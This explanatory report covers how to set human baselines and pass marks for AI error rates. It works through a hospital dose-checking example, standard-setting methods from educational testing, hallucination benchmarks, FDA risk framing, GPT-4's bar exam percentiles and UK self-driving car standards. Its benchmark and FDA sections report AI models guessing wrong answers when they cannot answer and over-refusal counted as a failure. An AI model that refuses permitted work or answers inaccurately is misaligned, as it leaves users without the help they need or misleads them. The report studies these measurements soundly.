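# Setting human baselines and pass marks for judging AI error rates

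## What a pass mark is and why people's error rates are used to set one

Organisations that want to hand a task to an artificial intelligence (AI) system need to decide whether the system makes too many mistakes. A common approach is to compare it with people who do the same work and turn that comparison into a pass mark, the score or error rate that separates acceptable from unacceptable performance. Specialists in educational testing call this a cut score. They have chosen cut scores for school examinations and professional licences for decades, and they use the term standard setting for the documented procedure that qualified judges follow to choose one. They have written a good deal about how to defend a pass mark, though nearly all of it concerns human candidates.

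Suppose a hospital is considering an AI that checks prescriptions for dangerous doses and errs in 4% of cases. That 4% is its error rate, the share of cases in which a person or system gives a wrong result. Error rates can also be expressed as the number of errors per unit of activity. A result is wrong if it differs from the reference answer, which is the answer the scorers treat as correct. To decide whether to use the AI, the hospital also needs to know how hard the prescriptions were, what happens to a patient after a wrong result, and how often the pharmacists who now do the checking get it wrong. Regulators of medicine and road traffic are as interested in this comparison with people as hospitals are.

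If the pharmacists err in 6% of the same cases, the AI compares well with them, but making fewer errors than the pharmacists doesn't show that it makes few enough. People who infer the second from the first usually fail to separate a measurement, a decision and a value judgement.

### A measurement, a decision and a value judgement

The human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people, called the reference group, on the task the AI is to do. A baseline such as "these pharmacists err in 6% of cases" is a factual claim. It may be wrong because the sample was small or the pharmacists were unusual, and better data would correct it.

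The pass mark is a decision made by someone with authority. It can be made well or badly, but no data could show it to be false. It depends on a value judgement about how much harm is tolerable, in this case how many patients the hospital will accept being hurt by wrong doses in return for quicker or cheaper checking.

A cutoff can move a long way even when the measurements stay the same. Michael Kane, then director of research for the National Conference of Bar Examiners, gives an example from American health guidelines in The Bar Examiner (2002). In June 1998 the National Institutes of Health lowered the body mass index at which an adult counts as overweight from 28 to 25. For someone five feet six inches tall, the threshold fell from about 170 pounds to about 155. This reclassified 29 million Americans as overweight, though their weight had not changed. Studies linking higher weights to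 illness supported the new threshold, but they showed a rising risk, and someone still had to decide where along it "overweight" begins.

*Setting Performance Standards* (Cizek, Bunch and Koons, 2004) quotes Kane's earlier distinction between a performance standard and a passing score. A performance standard is the minimally adequate level of performance for some purpose, stated as a concept ("catches dangerous doses reliably enough that patients on the ward are safe"). A passing score, or pass mark, is the point on a scale that puts the concept into operation ("errs in no more than 3% of cases"). *Setting Cut-Scores* (Ricker, 2006) calls the first policymaking and the second the operationalisation of the policy. The value judgement is made in the performance standard, so the quality of the pass mark depends on both that judgement and how well it is translated into a number.

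The distinction also determines who is responsible for what. Cizek and colleagues point out that expert panels rarely set standards themselves. They recommend a mark to a body such as a licensing agency or a medical board, which may adopt, adjust or reject it. In the hospital's case, statisticians can report the pharmacists' error rate and pharmacists can advise on what counts as safe, but the people who run the hospital are responsible for the mark.

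The fact that pharmacists err in 6% of cases doesn't show that 6% is acceptable, unless somebody has judged it to be. A hospital may have put up with that rate because it had no better checker, or because nobody had counted the errors.

### Better than other people, or good enough for the job

A pass mark can be norm-referenced, meaning a candidate must do better than a given share of some group, or criterion-referenced, meaning a candidate must do well enough for the job, however anyone else performs.

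The same score can pass a mark based on people's error rates and fail one based on what the job requires. Suppose an AI and twenty pharmacists check the same set of prescriptions, and the AI gets 4% wrong, a lower error rate than sixteen of the pharmacists. If the hospital's mark is "better than three quarters of our pharmacists", the AI passes. But suppose the hospital has also followed wrong results through to the ward and found that the nurses who give the drugs can catch them dependably only while no more than 2% of checks go wrong. If the mark is 2%, the AI fails, and so do most of the pharmacists. Conversely, if the pharmacists err in 1% of cases and the ward can cope with 5%, an AI at 4% is worse than the staff but good enough for the job.

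Real examinations mix the two kinds, and their designers don't always say so. *Standards and Criteria* (Glass, 1976), a monograph on setting educational standards, describes two American cases. California let students over sixteen leave high school early if they passed an examination, and set the passing score at the 50th percentile of graduating seniors, which is openly norm-referenced. Arizona required its seniors to reach 9.0 "grade-equivalent units" in reading. This standard also compared pupils with other pupils, although it looks like a level of skill, because 9.0 units is defined as the median score of ninth-graders in September.

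Norm-referenced marks move with the group, so a hospital with tired or badly trained pharmacists would set its AI an easy test. *Setting Standards* notes that such a mark picks out the most able candidates but does not guarantee that any of them is skilled. For professional licences, testing specialists therefore favour marks based on criteria. California's Department of Consumer Affairs starts from a minimum acceptable level of competence for safe practice, and the American testing code that Cizek and colleagues quote bars examiners from adjusting a licensing mark to control how many people pass. The equivalent abuse with AI would be to adjust the mark until a favoured product passes.

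One reason to use other people's error rates to set a pass mark is that views about what people should do depend on beliefs about what people can do. *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, a guide by Zieky and Perie from the Educational Testing Service, argues that all cut scores ultimately rest on norms for this reason. No school, for example, would require pupils to run a mile in three minutes. The guide says it is better to give judges real performance data than to let each judge guess. The alternative, which Glass mocked as "counting backwards from 100%", is to start from perfection and subtract an allowance for human error, which one expert puts at 5% and another at 20%. Performance data at least limit how arbitrary that allowance can be. The statistician John Tukey told Glass that telephone operators never became more than 98% accurate, however intensively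 anyone trained them, so no operator could have met a mark of 99%.

This reasoning changes when the candidate is a machine, because a buyer may ask more of software than an examiner can fairly ask of people, whose attention is limited. For an AI, the human baseline is useful mainly because it describes the service patients would get if the hospital rejected the system. It also gives a rough idea of how much error the hospital has tolerated so far. These are good reasons to measure the baseline carefully, but they are not enough to justify using it as the pass mark.

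### What "defensible" means

To testing specialists, a defensible pass mark is one that can withstand critical scrutiny. Kane, in The Bar Examiner, cites the psychometrician Lee Cronbach's view that validation should find out what might be wrong with an interpretation of scores, and that a claim becomes credible by surviving serious attempts to falsify it.

Critics look first at who chose the mark. The main American code of practice is the *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014 edition), which the American Educational Research Association and two partner bodies have published in successive editions since 1966. Cizek and colleagues quote the preceding edition, of 1999. Under that edition, organisers should report how they selected their judges (also called panel members), what qualifications and training the judges had, whether they decided independently and how far they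 agreed. The group should also be large and representative enough that repeating the exercise would give much the same result. Zieky and Perie put the number at 10 to 15 judges. For the dose-checking AI, the panel would consist of practising pharmacists and others who know what a missed overdose does, and would not include the system's developer.

The procedure matters as much as the people. In one definition, modelled on legal due process, Cizek and colleagues describe standard setting as "the proper following of a prescribed, rational system of rules or procedures" that ends in a number. Zieky and Perie advise managers to keep records detailed enough for someone to reconstruct and defend every step after the participants have forgotten it, including the judges' ratings at each stage and the reasons for any later adjustment. The records should also show when the mark was set. Leo Nedelsky,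 who published one of the first formal methods in 1954, wanted instructors to agree on their allowances before they knew any student's score. A hospital that sets its mark after seeing the AI's results will struggle to persuade anyone that those results did not determine the mark.

A well-run meeting can still produce a bad pass mark, so defending the mark requires evidence that it separates competent people from incompetent ones. Kane (1994), in *Validating the Performance Standards Associated with Passing Scores*, breaks this into two assumptions. The first is that the passing score corresponds to the performance standard, meaning that people above the score are likely to meet the standard and people below it are not. The second is that the standard itself is reasonable, given the purpose of the decision. Kane suggests checking these assumptions by asking whether the procedure suited the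 purpose, whether the results are consistent with one another, and whether they agree with some external criterion. In the hospital, an external check might compare the real dosing incidents of pharmacists who score above and below the proposed mark. If the two groups have similar records, the mark does not separate safer pharmacists from less safe ones. If their records differ, the hospital has evidence about pharmacists, but it would need separate grounds for thinking that the same score means the same thing for a machine, which may make different mistakes.

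The last step is to review the consequences of the pass mark, which Zieky and Perie recommend doing after at least one round of use. The review checks whether failure rates are far from those expected and whether the benefits outweigh the harm. Some of this work can be done earlier. Glass describes a large Florida school district that in the summer of 1975 changed its definition of "mentally retarded", the term of the day, from an IQ below 75 to a combination of several indicators, each with its own cut-off. Very few children fell below every cut-off, so in September the special classes emptied and their pupils joined ordinary classes, whose teachers had neither the training nor the materials for them. After a chaotic month the district went back to the old rule. An organisation that requires an AI to clear several pass marks at once faces a similar problem, because nearly every system may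 fail at least one of them even if each mark looks lenient.

### The objection that every pass mark is arbitrary

In a monograph that became a much-debated journal article in 1978, Glass reviewed six families of methods for setting pass marks. He concluded that every attempt to derive a criterion score was "either blatantly arbitrary or derives from a set of arbitrary premises", and he did not think better procedures would solve this problem.

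Part of his case is that items testing the same skill can differ widely in difficulty. Two items on one reading test both required second-graders to recognise a word containing "ir", but 88% of pupils got "girl" right and only 56% got "firm" right. A rule such as "eight out of ten correct" can therefore be easier or harder to meet depending on the items chosen, even within a very narrow skill. Similarly, an AI's 4% error rate could become 1% or 10% with a different mix of prescriptions.

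Glass's most striking evidence comes from a 1976 experiment by Andrews and Hecht, in which the same eight judges set a pass mark for the same 180-question professional certification exam twice, using two different methods. Both methods, like the now more common Angoff method, relied on a borderline practitioner, an imagined person only just competent enough to be allowed to do the work. Using one method, the judges concluded that such a person should answer 69% of the questions correctly, and using the other, 46%. Glass estimated, on his own assumptions about the spread of scores, that the first mark would pass 7% of candidates and the second 63%.

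He also doubted that the borderline practitioner corresponds to anything real. Whatever typing speed is proposed as the minimum for holding a job as a secretary, someone will find a working secretary who types more slowly. He didn't think borrowing a pass mark from an existing licence helped either, because he believed that labour supply and demand determined those marks almost entirely. If he was right, a developer who announces that an AI has "passed the licensing exam" may be relying on a pass mark that had little to do with competence.

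Glass's remedy was to compare performances. He argued that people can seldom say whether a level of performance is good, but they readily agree on whether it is better or worse than another. This is about the strongest argument for using a human baseline. It does not avoid the problem, though, as Glass conceded. Someone must still decide how much worse is tolerable. For an AI, that amount is the non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall against the human baseline that still counts as acceptable. Choosing it takes the same kind of judgement as choosing a pass mark.

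Shepard's 1980 review, *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, sets out the most widely adopted reply, which came from the educational researcher James Popham. "Arbitrary" has two meanings. A mark may be arbitrary because it rests on judgement, which everyone in the field accepts, or because it is thoughtless and capricious, which careful work can prevent. Kane adds that American courts use the word in the second sense. On this view, there is no true mark to discover, and Zieky and Perie say outright that even perfect judges with a perfect method would not find one. The panel chooses a mark and gives reasons that others can challenge.

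How far the reply holds depends on the task. Kane thought Glass's blanket rejection of pass marks was unjustified because some marks clearly follow from the work. A lifeguard must be able to swim out and bring back a struggling person, so there is limited room to argue about the distance. Courts threw out old height and weight rules for police and firefighters when employers could not connect them to the job, and tests of what the work demands replaced them. But Kane could find no compelling reason to set the mathematics requirement for a high school diploma at one level rather than another, because school-leavers go on to such different lives. Pass marks are easiest to defend for specific tasks where failure carries a specific risk. That makes an AI that only checks doses a fairly good candidate for a pass mark and a general-purpose assistant a poor one.

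Several of Glass's critics also argued that flawed standards are better than none. Shepard accepts this only if there is evidence that somebody will make pass-or-fail decisions anyway and that the standard's benefits outweigh the harm from the mistakes it causes. Deployment usually meets the first condition, because a hospital must decide whether to use the system. A laboratory that only wants to know whether this year's model beats last year's doesn't need a pass mark and can follow Glass's advice.

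One difficulty remains despite these replies. Shepard observes that candidates just above and just below a mark are virtually indistinguishable, so a verdict is least trustworthy when the result is close to the mark. With a mark of 5%, the hospital has good grounds for treating a system that errs in 1% of cases differently from one that errs in 12%, but almost none for treating 4.9% differently from 5.1%. Near the mark, it will sometimes accept a system that is not good enough (a false pass) and sometimes reject one that is (a false fail). Moving the mark makes one of these mistakes less common but the other more common. Zieky and Perie note that a false pass is clearly the worse mistake in a test that licenses airline pilots. In most school settings, reasonable people disagree about which is worse, and more data would not settle the matter because they disagree about values.

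## State the decision and weigh the errors

Before it measures anyone, the hospital should write down what it is deciding and how bad each kind of mistake would be, for the same reason it should set its pass mark before seeing the AI's results.

In *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric*, Sarmah, Li and colleagues (2024) found little research on where to set thresholds for language models, the systems behind chatbots. They based a procedure on how financial firms manage the risk of their own models. The people responsible for a model first define its use, what could go wrong there, and how much risk they will tolerate. They then turn that tolerance into acceptable error rates.

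### What to write down first

For the dose checker, the statement might read as follows. The AI will check prescriptions for adult inpatients and flag any dose above the safe maximum. Ward pharmacists will read its alerts and decide what to do, and the AI will not block or change a prescription itself. The hospital will count errors per prescription checked.

Details like these determine which evidence is relevant. Results from outpatients would not be enough to judge the AI's use with inpatients, who are sicker and take more drugs at once. A trial in which specialists read the alerts would not be enough either if the night shift will rely on junior staff. How independently the AI acts also matters. A pharmacist who sees only the alerts can dismiss false alarms but cannot catch a dangerous dose that the AI let through.

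An AI's error rate can look lower or higher depending on the unit of exposure, the activity over which the hospital counts errors. If an AI errs on 4% of prescriptions and its errors are independent, it will make at least one error for about 28% of patients who take eight drugs (1 − 0.96⁸ ≈ 0.28). The hospital should also record how many checks it expects the AI to make, since even a low error rate can hurt many people over millions of checks.

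The hospital should also compare the harm of a false pass with that of a false fail. If it accepts a bad checker, patients receive overdoses that the pharmacists would have caught, and if it rejects a good one, patients continue to suffer errors that the AI would have prevented. Suppose the hospital judges a false pass to be 20 times as harmful, and let p be the probability, given the test results, that the AI is not good enough. The expected harm is 20p from accepting the AI and 1 − p from rejecting it, so the hospital should accept only if p is below 1/21, or just under 5%. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, it could accept at any p below 50%.

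That 5% is a limit on doubt about the AI, separate from the AI's error rate. Sarmah and colleagues conflate the two when they translate a tolerance for 5% "hallucination" (made-up content) into a required 95% confidence level. A hospital could tolerate errors in 5% of cases and still want to be 99% sure that the true rate is no higher.

### Misses, false alarms and abstentions

A single error rate combines mistakes that do very different damage. For the dose checker, a false positive is an alarm about a safe prescription, and a false negative is a dangerous prescription that it misses. If 100 of 10,000 prescriptions are dangerous, an AI that misses 5 of them and raises 395 false alarms has the same 4% error rate as one that misses 80 and raises 320 false alarms. A program that never raised an alarm would have an error rate of only 1%, but it would miss all 100 dangerous prescriptions.

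The hospital should state which outcome it calls positive, because usage varies. Sarmah and colleagues treat an output that passes a quality check as positive, so their false positives are bad outputs that get through, which the hospital would call misses. Most checkers score each case and raise an alarm above some cutoff. Lowering the cutoff catches more dangerous doses but produces more false alarms. Sarmah and colleagues describe several methods for choosing a cutoff, including plotting this trade-off at every cutoff on a ROC curve and picking the point that matches the organisation's tolerance. If no cutoff keeps both misses and false alarms within their limits, the system is not good enough for the job.

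A checker can also decline to answer and pass the case to somebody else. Counting abstentions as errors would make a system that abstains look as bad as one that answers wrongly, but leaving them out would let a system get a perfect score by answering only the easiest case. The testing firm Artificial Analysis separates abstentions from wrong answers in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, its benchmark of factual questions in fields such as health, law and software engineering. Its hallucination rate shows how often a model guesses when it can't give the correct answer, and is calculated by dividing the number of wrong answers by the total of wrong, partial and missing answers.

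Leading models differ widely on this measure. In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% and its Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol at 55% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. Each rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not among all questions. If one model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, and another answers only 30 correctly and guesses on 4% of the rest, both give about three wrong answers, but the second leaves about 67 questions without a proper answer.

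Accuracy alone is no better a guide. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from its predecessor's 92%, while accuracy had risen only modestly. The firm's net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. Gemini 4 Carbon led on that score with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, although Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, as its scale suggests, Fable 5.1 gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, while Carbon gave about 5 wrong and 59 right.

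Whether Carbon's caution is worth nine fewer right answers depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. On these figures, Carbon is better if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, which is surely true for overdoses. But the net score doesn't penalize abstentions, and in a hospital a pharmacist has to deal with each one. The hospital should report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, for people as well as for AIs. If it counts a pharmacist's call to the prescriber for advice as an abstention, it should also count an AI's referral to a pharmacist as one.

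### Severity weights

Some errors also do more harm than others. A checker that wrongly flags a paracetamol dose as slightly too high wastes a minute, but one that misses a tenfold overdose of morphine may kill someone. A severity weight is a number representing how much worse one kind of error is than another. Multiplying the rate of each kind of error by its weight and adding the results gives a total that accounts for severity.

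Suppose two readers check the same cases and each errs in 5% of them. Reader A makes minor errors in 4.9% of cases and severe ones in 0.1%. Reader B makes minor errors in 4% and severe ones in 1%. With a weight of 1 for minor errors and 100 for severe ones, Reader A scores 4.9 + 10 = 14.9 per 100 cases, and Reader B scores 4 + 100 = 104. Reader B does about seven times as much weighted harm at the same error rate.

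The weight of 100 is a judgement, so the hospital should check whether a different weight would change its conclusion. The table also includes an AI that errs in only 3.2% of cases, with minor errors in 3% and severe errors in 0.2%.

| Weight of a severe error | Reader A | Reader B | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 14.0 | 5.0 |
| 19 | 6.8 | 23.0 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 14.9 | 104.0 | 23.0 |
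| 1,000 | 104.9 | 1,004.0 | 203.0 |

Reader A does less harm than Reader B at any weight above 1, so anyone who thinks severe errors are worse than minor ones must prefer Reader A. The choice between Reader A and the AI depends on the weight. The AI does less harm if a severe error is less than 19 times as bad as a minor one, and more harm if it is worse than that. Two people who set the weight at 50 and 500 can agree to prefer Reader A, but two who set it at 10 and 100 need to keep discussing the weight.

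As with the pass mark, the people who run the hospital should choose the weights, with advice from its staff and none from the developer. They should also ask patients, who bear the harm. Sarmah and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from behavioural finance, in which researchers offer people hypothetical trade-offs and fit a curve to their answers. In a simple version, the hospital would ask each adviser how many needless phone calls to doctors they would accept to prevent one serious overdose. If the advisers answer separately, the spread of their answers gives the range of weights to test. Sarmah and colleagues leave the details to others and note that risk-tolerance questionnaires have known limitations.

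Heavy weights make scores unstable because a few rare errors then account for most of the total. In a test of 1,000 cases, Reader A would make one severe error on average. But Reader A would have a 37% chance of making none, for a score of about 4.9, and an 18% chance of making exactly two, for a score of about 24.9. A weighted total also allows an AI to make up for one severe error by avoiding 100 minor ones, which some people will find unacceptable whatever the weights. A hospital that objects can set a separate limit on severe errors, but the AI then has to meet two pass marks.

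### How independently the AI acts and what a wrong answer does

How much harm an error does depends partly on the safeguards that could catch it before it affects the patient. In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) outlined a way to consider this alongside severity for medical products that use generative AI, in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA described it as a discussion paper, not as guidance or policy. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a chart whose horizontal axis shows how much the software does by itself and whose vertical axis shows the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

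*FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the four positions on the horizontal axis with examples. Software may inform without directing anyone, as when it estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble. It may direct action, as when it strongly urges someone to seek emergency care. It may also act under a clinician's supervision or with full autonomy. Risk generally rises along this axis, but the consequences can matter more than the position. An AI that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat poses less risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

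Advice can carry high risk too. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by the consultancy Innolitics, the FDA places a suggestion to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy low on the chart, but it places advice about adjusting insulin or going to hospital with chest pain high. Functions that patients use directly may rank higher than those for clinicians, because patients can't check the output. Careful wording may not lower the ranking. According to *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hall Render, the FDA thinks that advice becomes more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not change this.

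The FDA also recognises that errors in either direction cause harm. Hall Render notes that a tool that sends too few people for care may delay treatment, while one that sends too many causes anxiety and unnecessary care, and over time erodes trust. Innolitics adds that the FDA's proposed tests count refusing too often as a failure.

Under this scheme, the same dose checker could occupy several positions. If it adds a note for a pharmacist who checks every prescription anyway, many of its misses will do no harm. If it releases prescriptions to the ward with no pharmacist involved, only the nurses can catch a miss before it reaches the patient. An error rate of 4% might be tolerable in the first arrangement but indefensible in the second.

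The hospital can use the chart to decide whether its pass mark should be stricter or looser, but the chart does not give the tolerable error rate. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the chart to ISO 14971, a medical device standard that weighs the probability of harm against its severity. Less oversight makes a wrong output more likely to harm someone, but neither axis measures how often the AI produces wrong outputs, so the comparison is only partly right. Lenz also notes that the FDA does not explain how developers should derive their acceptance criteria, although it suggests a median clinician as one possible comparator. Lawyers at Covington observe in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA has not said how much scrutiny each region of the chart would bring.

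### Stating a tolerance that others can check

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have mostly avoided giving such numbers. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve of them published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks such as AI-enabled biological weapons. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored these policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on the criteria for defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, in terms of the probability and severity of harm. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

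The reviewers scored the policies' contents, which may differ from what the companies do. They acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement and that low marks may be natural in so young a field. Still, outsiders cannot check a tolerance that a company keeps private. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated tolerance still sets one implicitly, through the precautions it chooses, and that outsiders then struggle to scrutinise it. A stated figure also makes it obvious when someone relaxes it. If the hospital writes "no more than one missed tenfold overdose per 100,000 prescriptions", everyone can see a later change to three, whereas if it writes "no unacceptable errors", it can accept more missed overdoses without changing the wording.

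Several of the companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which is in effect a norm-referenced pass mark. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry, because each company could accept more risk as the others did and still follow its own policy.

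## Choose which people the AI is compared with

Once the hospital has written down its decision, it has to choose which people's errors to compare with the AI's. This choice can determine the conclusion before anyone runs a test, as it did in a well-known claim about an exam for lawyers.

### One exam score against four groups

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the language model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test American law graduates take to become lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Newspapers and legal scholars repeated the figure, but OpenAI gave no source for it, and the body that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) tried to work out which test takers GPT-4 had been compared with.

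GPT-4's reported score was 298 out of 400. Illinois used to publish percentile charts for a similar exam, and its February 2019 chart put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July, and they score much lower. On the same scale, the median score in Illinois was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

Martínez therefore placed GPT-4's score among July takers, again using an Illinois chart, and then among first-time takers and people who passed, two groups for which no chart exists. For these two groups, Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve, took its centre from official figures for first-time takers, and inferred its width from New York's pass rate. Martínez then removed everyone below 270, the most common passing score, to leave the people who could go on to practise law.

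| GPT-4's percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile among those who passed, but its results give the 45th, and its own table assigns the 48th to a score of 300.)

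Changing the comparison group cut GPT-4's rank by half, even though its answers stayed the same. Its rank fell most on the essays, which carry half the marks. Its essays would have been better than those of only about one in seven of the people who passed.

Each of these groups can be a reasonable comparison. The July figures describe everyone who sat the main exam of the year, and the first-time figures avoid counting people again each time they fail. But someone deciding whether to ask GPT-4 or a lawyer for advice can't hire a person who failed the exam, so only the last row is relevant to that decision. Even that row compares GPT-4 with new lawyers on an exam, and Martínez doubts that the exam closely resembles legal practice.

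The percentiles also depend on who marked the essays and how the testers prompted GPT-4. The lawyers who marked its essays had no official rubric and no training as bar examiners, so its essay score may be too high or too low. On the multiple-choice questions, Martínez found that GPT-4 got 70.9% right with a bare instruction and 79.5% with a carefully written one that included worked examples. Among people who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles. A claim that compares an AI with people needs to state how the testers set up the AI as well as who the people were.

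### What each group is good for

The hospital has at least seven groups to choose from, and each answers a different question about the dose checker.

| Reference group | Question it answers | When it is the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Can the AI do what an ordinary person can? | The work needs training that most people lack |
| Average practitioner | Would there be fewer errors if the AI replaced the whole workforce? | The AI would replace only some of the workforce, or a few very poor practitioners account for most of the errors |
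| Borderline practitioner | Would we license a person who performed like this? | New licence-holders get supervision that the AI won't |
| Careful practitioner | Is the AI as good as someone doing the job properly? | Nobody can say who these people are or measure them |
| Best expert | Can the AI do better than anyone? | Users could never have had the best expert |
| Panel's consensus | Is the AI as good as several experts pooling their judgement? | One person normally does the work alone |
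| Help available without the AI | Will users be better off? | The existing help is so poor that beating it proves little |

The average practitioner is the most popular choice and probably the most misleading. Suppose the hospital has ten pharmacists who each check the same number of prescriptions. Nine of them err in 3% of cases and the tenth errs in 23%, so their average error rate is 5%. An AI that errs in 4% of cases would reduce total errors if it replaced all ten, but it would increase them if it replaced only the nine better pharmacists. Retraining the tenth pharmacist would be cheaper than either replacement.

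"Average" can also mean the median practitioner, the one in the middle when all are ranked by error rate. Here the median is 3%, so the AI fails. The median is a stricter standard than the mean whenever a few people make a large share of the mistakes, so a hospital that promises to match "the average pharmacist" should specify which it is using.

Testing specialists built their methods around the borderline practitioner, which makes sense for licensing people. A newly qualified pharmacist who only just passed will work beside senior colleagues, handle a limited number of prescriptions and usually improve. An AI dose checker may handle every prescription in the hospital from its first day. The borderline standard suits an AI best when it works under similar supervision.

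A panel's consensus sets a much higher bar than its members do individually. If three pharmacists each err in 6% of cases, and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be wrong in about 1% of cases (3 × 0.06² × 0.94 + 0.06³ ≈ 0.010). Real pharmacists share training and blind spots, so the gain would be smaller. Still, a hospital that asks an AI to match a panel is holding it to a standard that none of its pharmacists can meet alone. That is fair if a panel would otherwise make the decision, as with some cancer treatment, but hard to justify if one pharmacist would.

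A baseline set by the top-scoring expert is likely to be too high, because the top score partly reflects luck. Suppose 20 experts each answer 100 questions, and all have a true accuracy of 90%. The top scorer will get about 95 right through luck alone. Adding more experts raises the top score further, even though no one is more accurate. Testers who want to compare the AI with the best expert should choose that person using one set of questions and measure the baseline on another.

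The help available without the AI can differ from one shift to the next. Suppose pharmacists miss 6% of dangerous doses during the day, but no pharmacist works at night. An AI checker that misses 15% would be worse than the pharmacists during the day but much better than nothing at night. But the hospital may come to see the lack of a night pharmacist as unavoidable. If it could afford one and is buying the AI to avoid hiring one, the AI should be compared with a pharmacist at night too.

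### Britain's careful and competent driver

The British government has had to make this choice for self-driving cars, and much of the argument took place in public. It began with a four-year review by the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland. According to the Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (17 June 2026), the Commissions put forward three possible standards. A self-driving car could be required to be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident (a crash for which the driver is to blame), or safer overall than the average human driver.

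These standards can be far apart. Suppose sober, attentive people drive 90% of all miles and crash once per million miles, while people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones drive the other 10% and crash ten times as often. The average is then 1.9 crashes per million miles (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10). A self-driving car that crashes 1.5 times per million miles is safer than the average driver but crashes 50% more often than the careful one. If the standard is a driver who never causes a crash, the limit is zero, and no finite amount of testing could prove that a car meets it.

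Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions' consultation agreed that self-driving cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. In January 2022 the Commissions recommended that the law require the transport secretary to publish a safety standard. The government of the day then proposed using a competent and careful human driver as the standard. Of those who responded to its plans, 56% supported this and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard. Others feared that the cars couldn't reach even this one, or that reaching it wouldn't reduce collisions.

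The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the roads should be safer than they would be without these vehicles.

The second aim adds another reference group, the people who would otherwise have been driving, and a car could meet one aim without the other. Self-driving taxis as safe as a careful driver might not make the roads any safer if they mainly replaced sober professional drivers or attracted passengers who would have taken the train. The Department for Transport expects vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to improve road safety overall. That is plausible if they replace a fair cross-section of today's drivers, including drunk and distracted ones.

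#### Why the government did not go higher

The Act allows a standard higher than that of a careful and competent driver. The draft statement of June 2026 sets the minimum at "equivalent" to that driver's standard, and the Department for Transport gives several reasons for this choice.

A careful and competent driver is almost by definition better than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or otherwise impaired. This leaves open how much better.

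Another argument is that nobody has defined a driver who is better than careful and competent. When the department asked what such a driver would do, many answers matched those it had received about careful and competent driving. The argument would be stronger if "careful and competent" were itself defined, but the department concedes that its call for evidence produced no clear definition.

The department also wants to match international rules, which use the same standard. It expects extra British requirements to slow down authorisation, so that the cars would arrive later and any lives they would have saved in the meantime would be lost. How much this matters depends on how many cars could pass a stricter test. The consultation cites crash figures from the American operator Waymo that are far better than an average driver's, though they come from one company on American roads. If a company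 like that could easily meet a higher standard, the delay would affect its weaker rivals. Keeping those rivals off the road could still lead to more deaths if their cars are safer than the drivers they would replace.

#### The objections

Before drafting the statement, the department asked for evidence and received 80 responses, 65 from organisations such as insurers, road safety groups and vehicle developers. Its summary, also published as the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), reports that a number of respondents thought the standard too low. Some said it implied that the government accepted the present number of deaths and serious injuries. That goes too far, because the standard excludes careless and drunk drivers, who cause some of those deaths. But careful drivers kill people too, and the government's road safety strategy aims to cut deaths and serious injuries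 by 65% by 2035.

Other respondents argued that machines with better sensors and unbroken attention should have to make use of them. Some wanted the cars to react faster than the 1.6 seconds that courts treat as reasonable for a human driver. Some also worried that the public would reject cars that were only as safe as human drivers. The consultation cites a survey report by the consultancy DG Cities that found that a standard above "careful and competent" could significantly increase public support.

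However, some respondents feared that higher costs would keep companies out of Britain, and one thought that very cautious cars would provoke the drivers behind them to drive more aggressively.

The strongest objection to using the standard as a pass mark is that it is too vague to test. A few respondents pointed out that case law contains no absolute standard for careless driving, so it can't supply one for careful driving either. Others said that any comparison with people would need a lot of data, and suggested judging the cars' design and engineering first and comparing their crashes with people's later.

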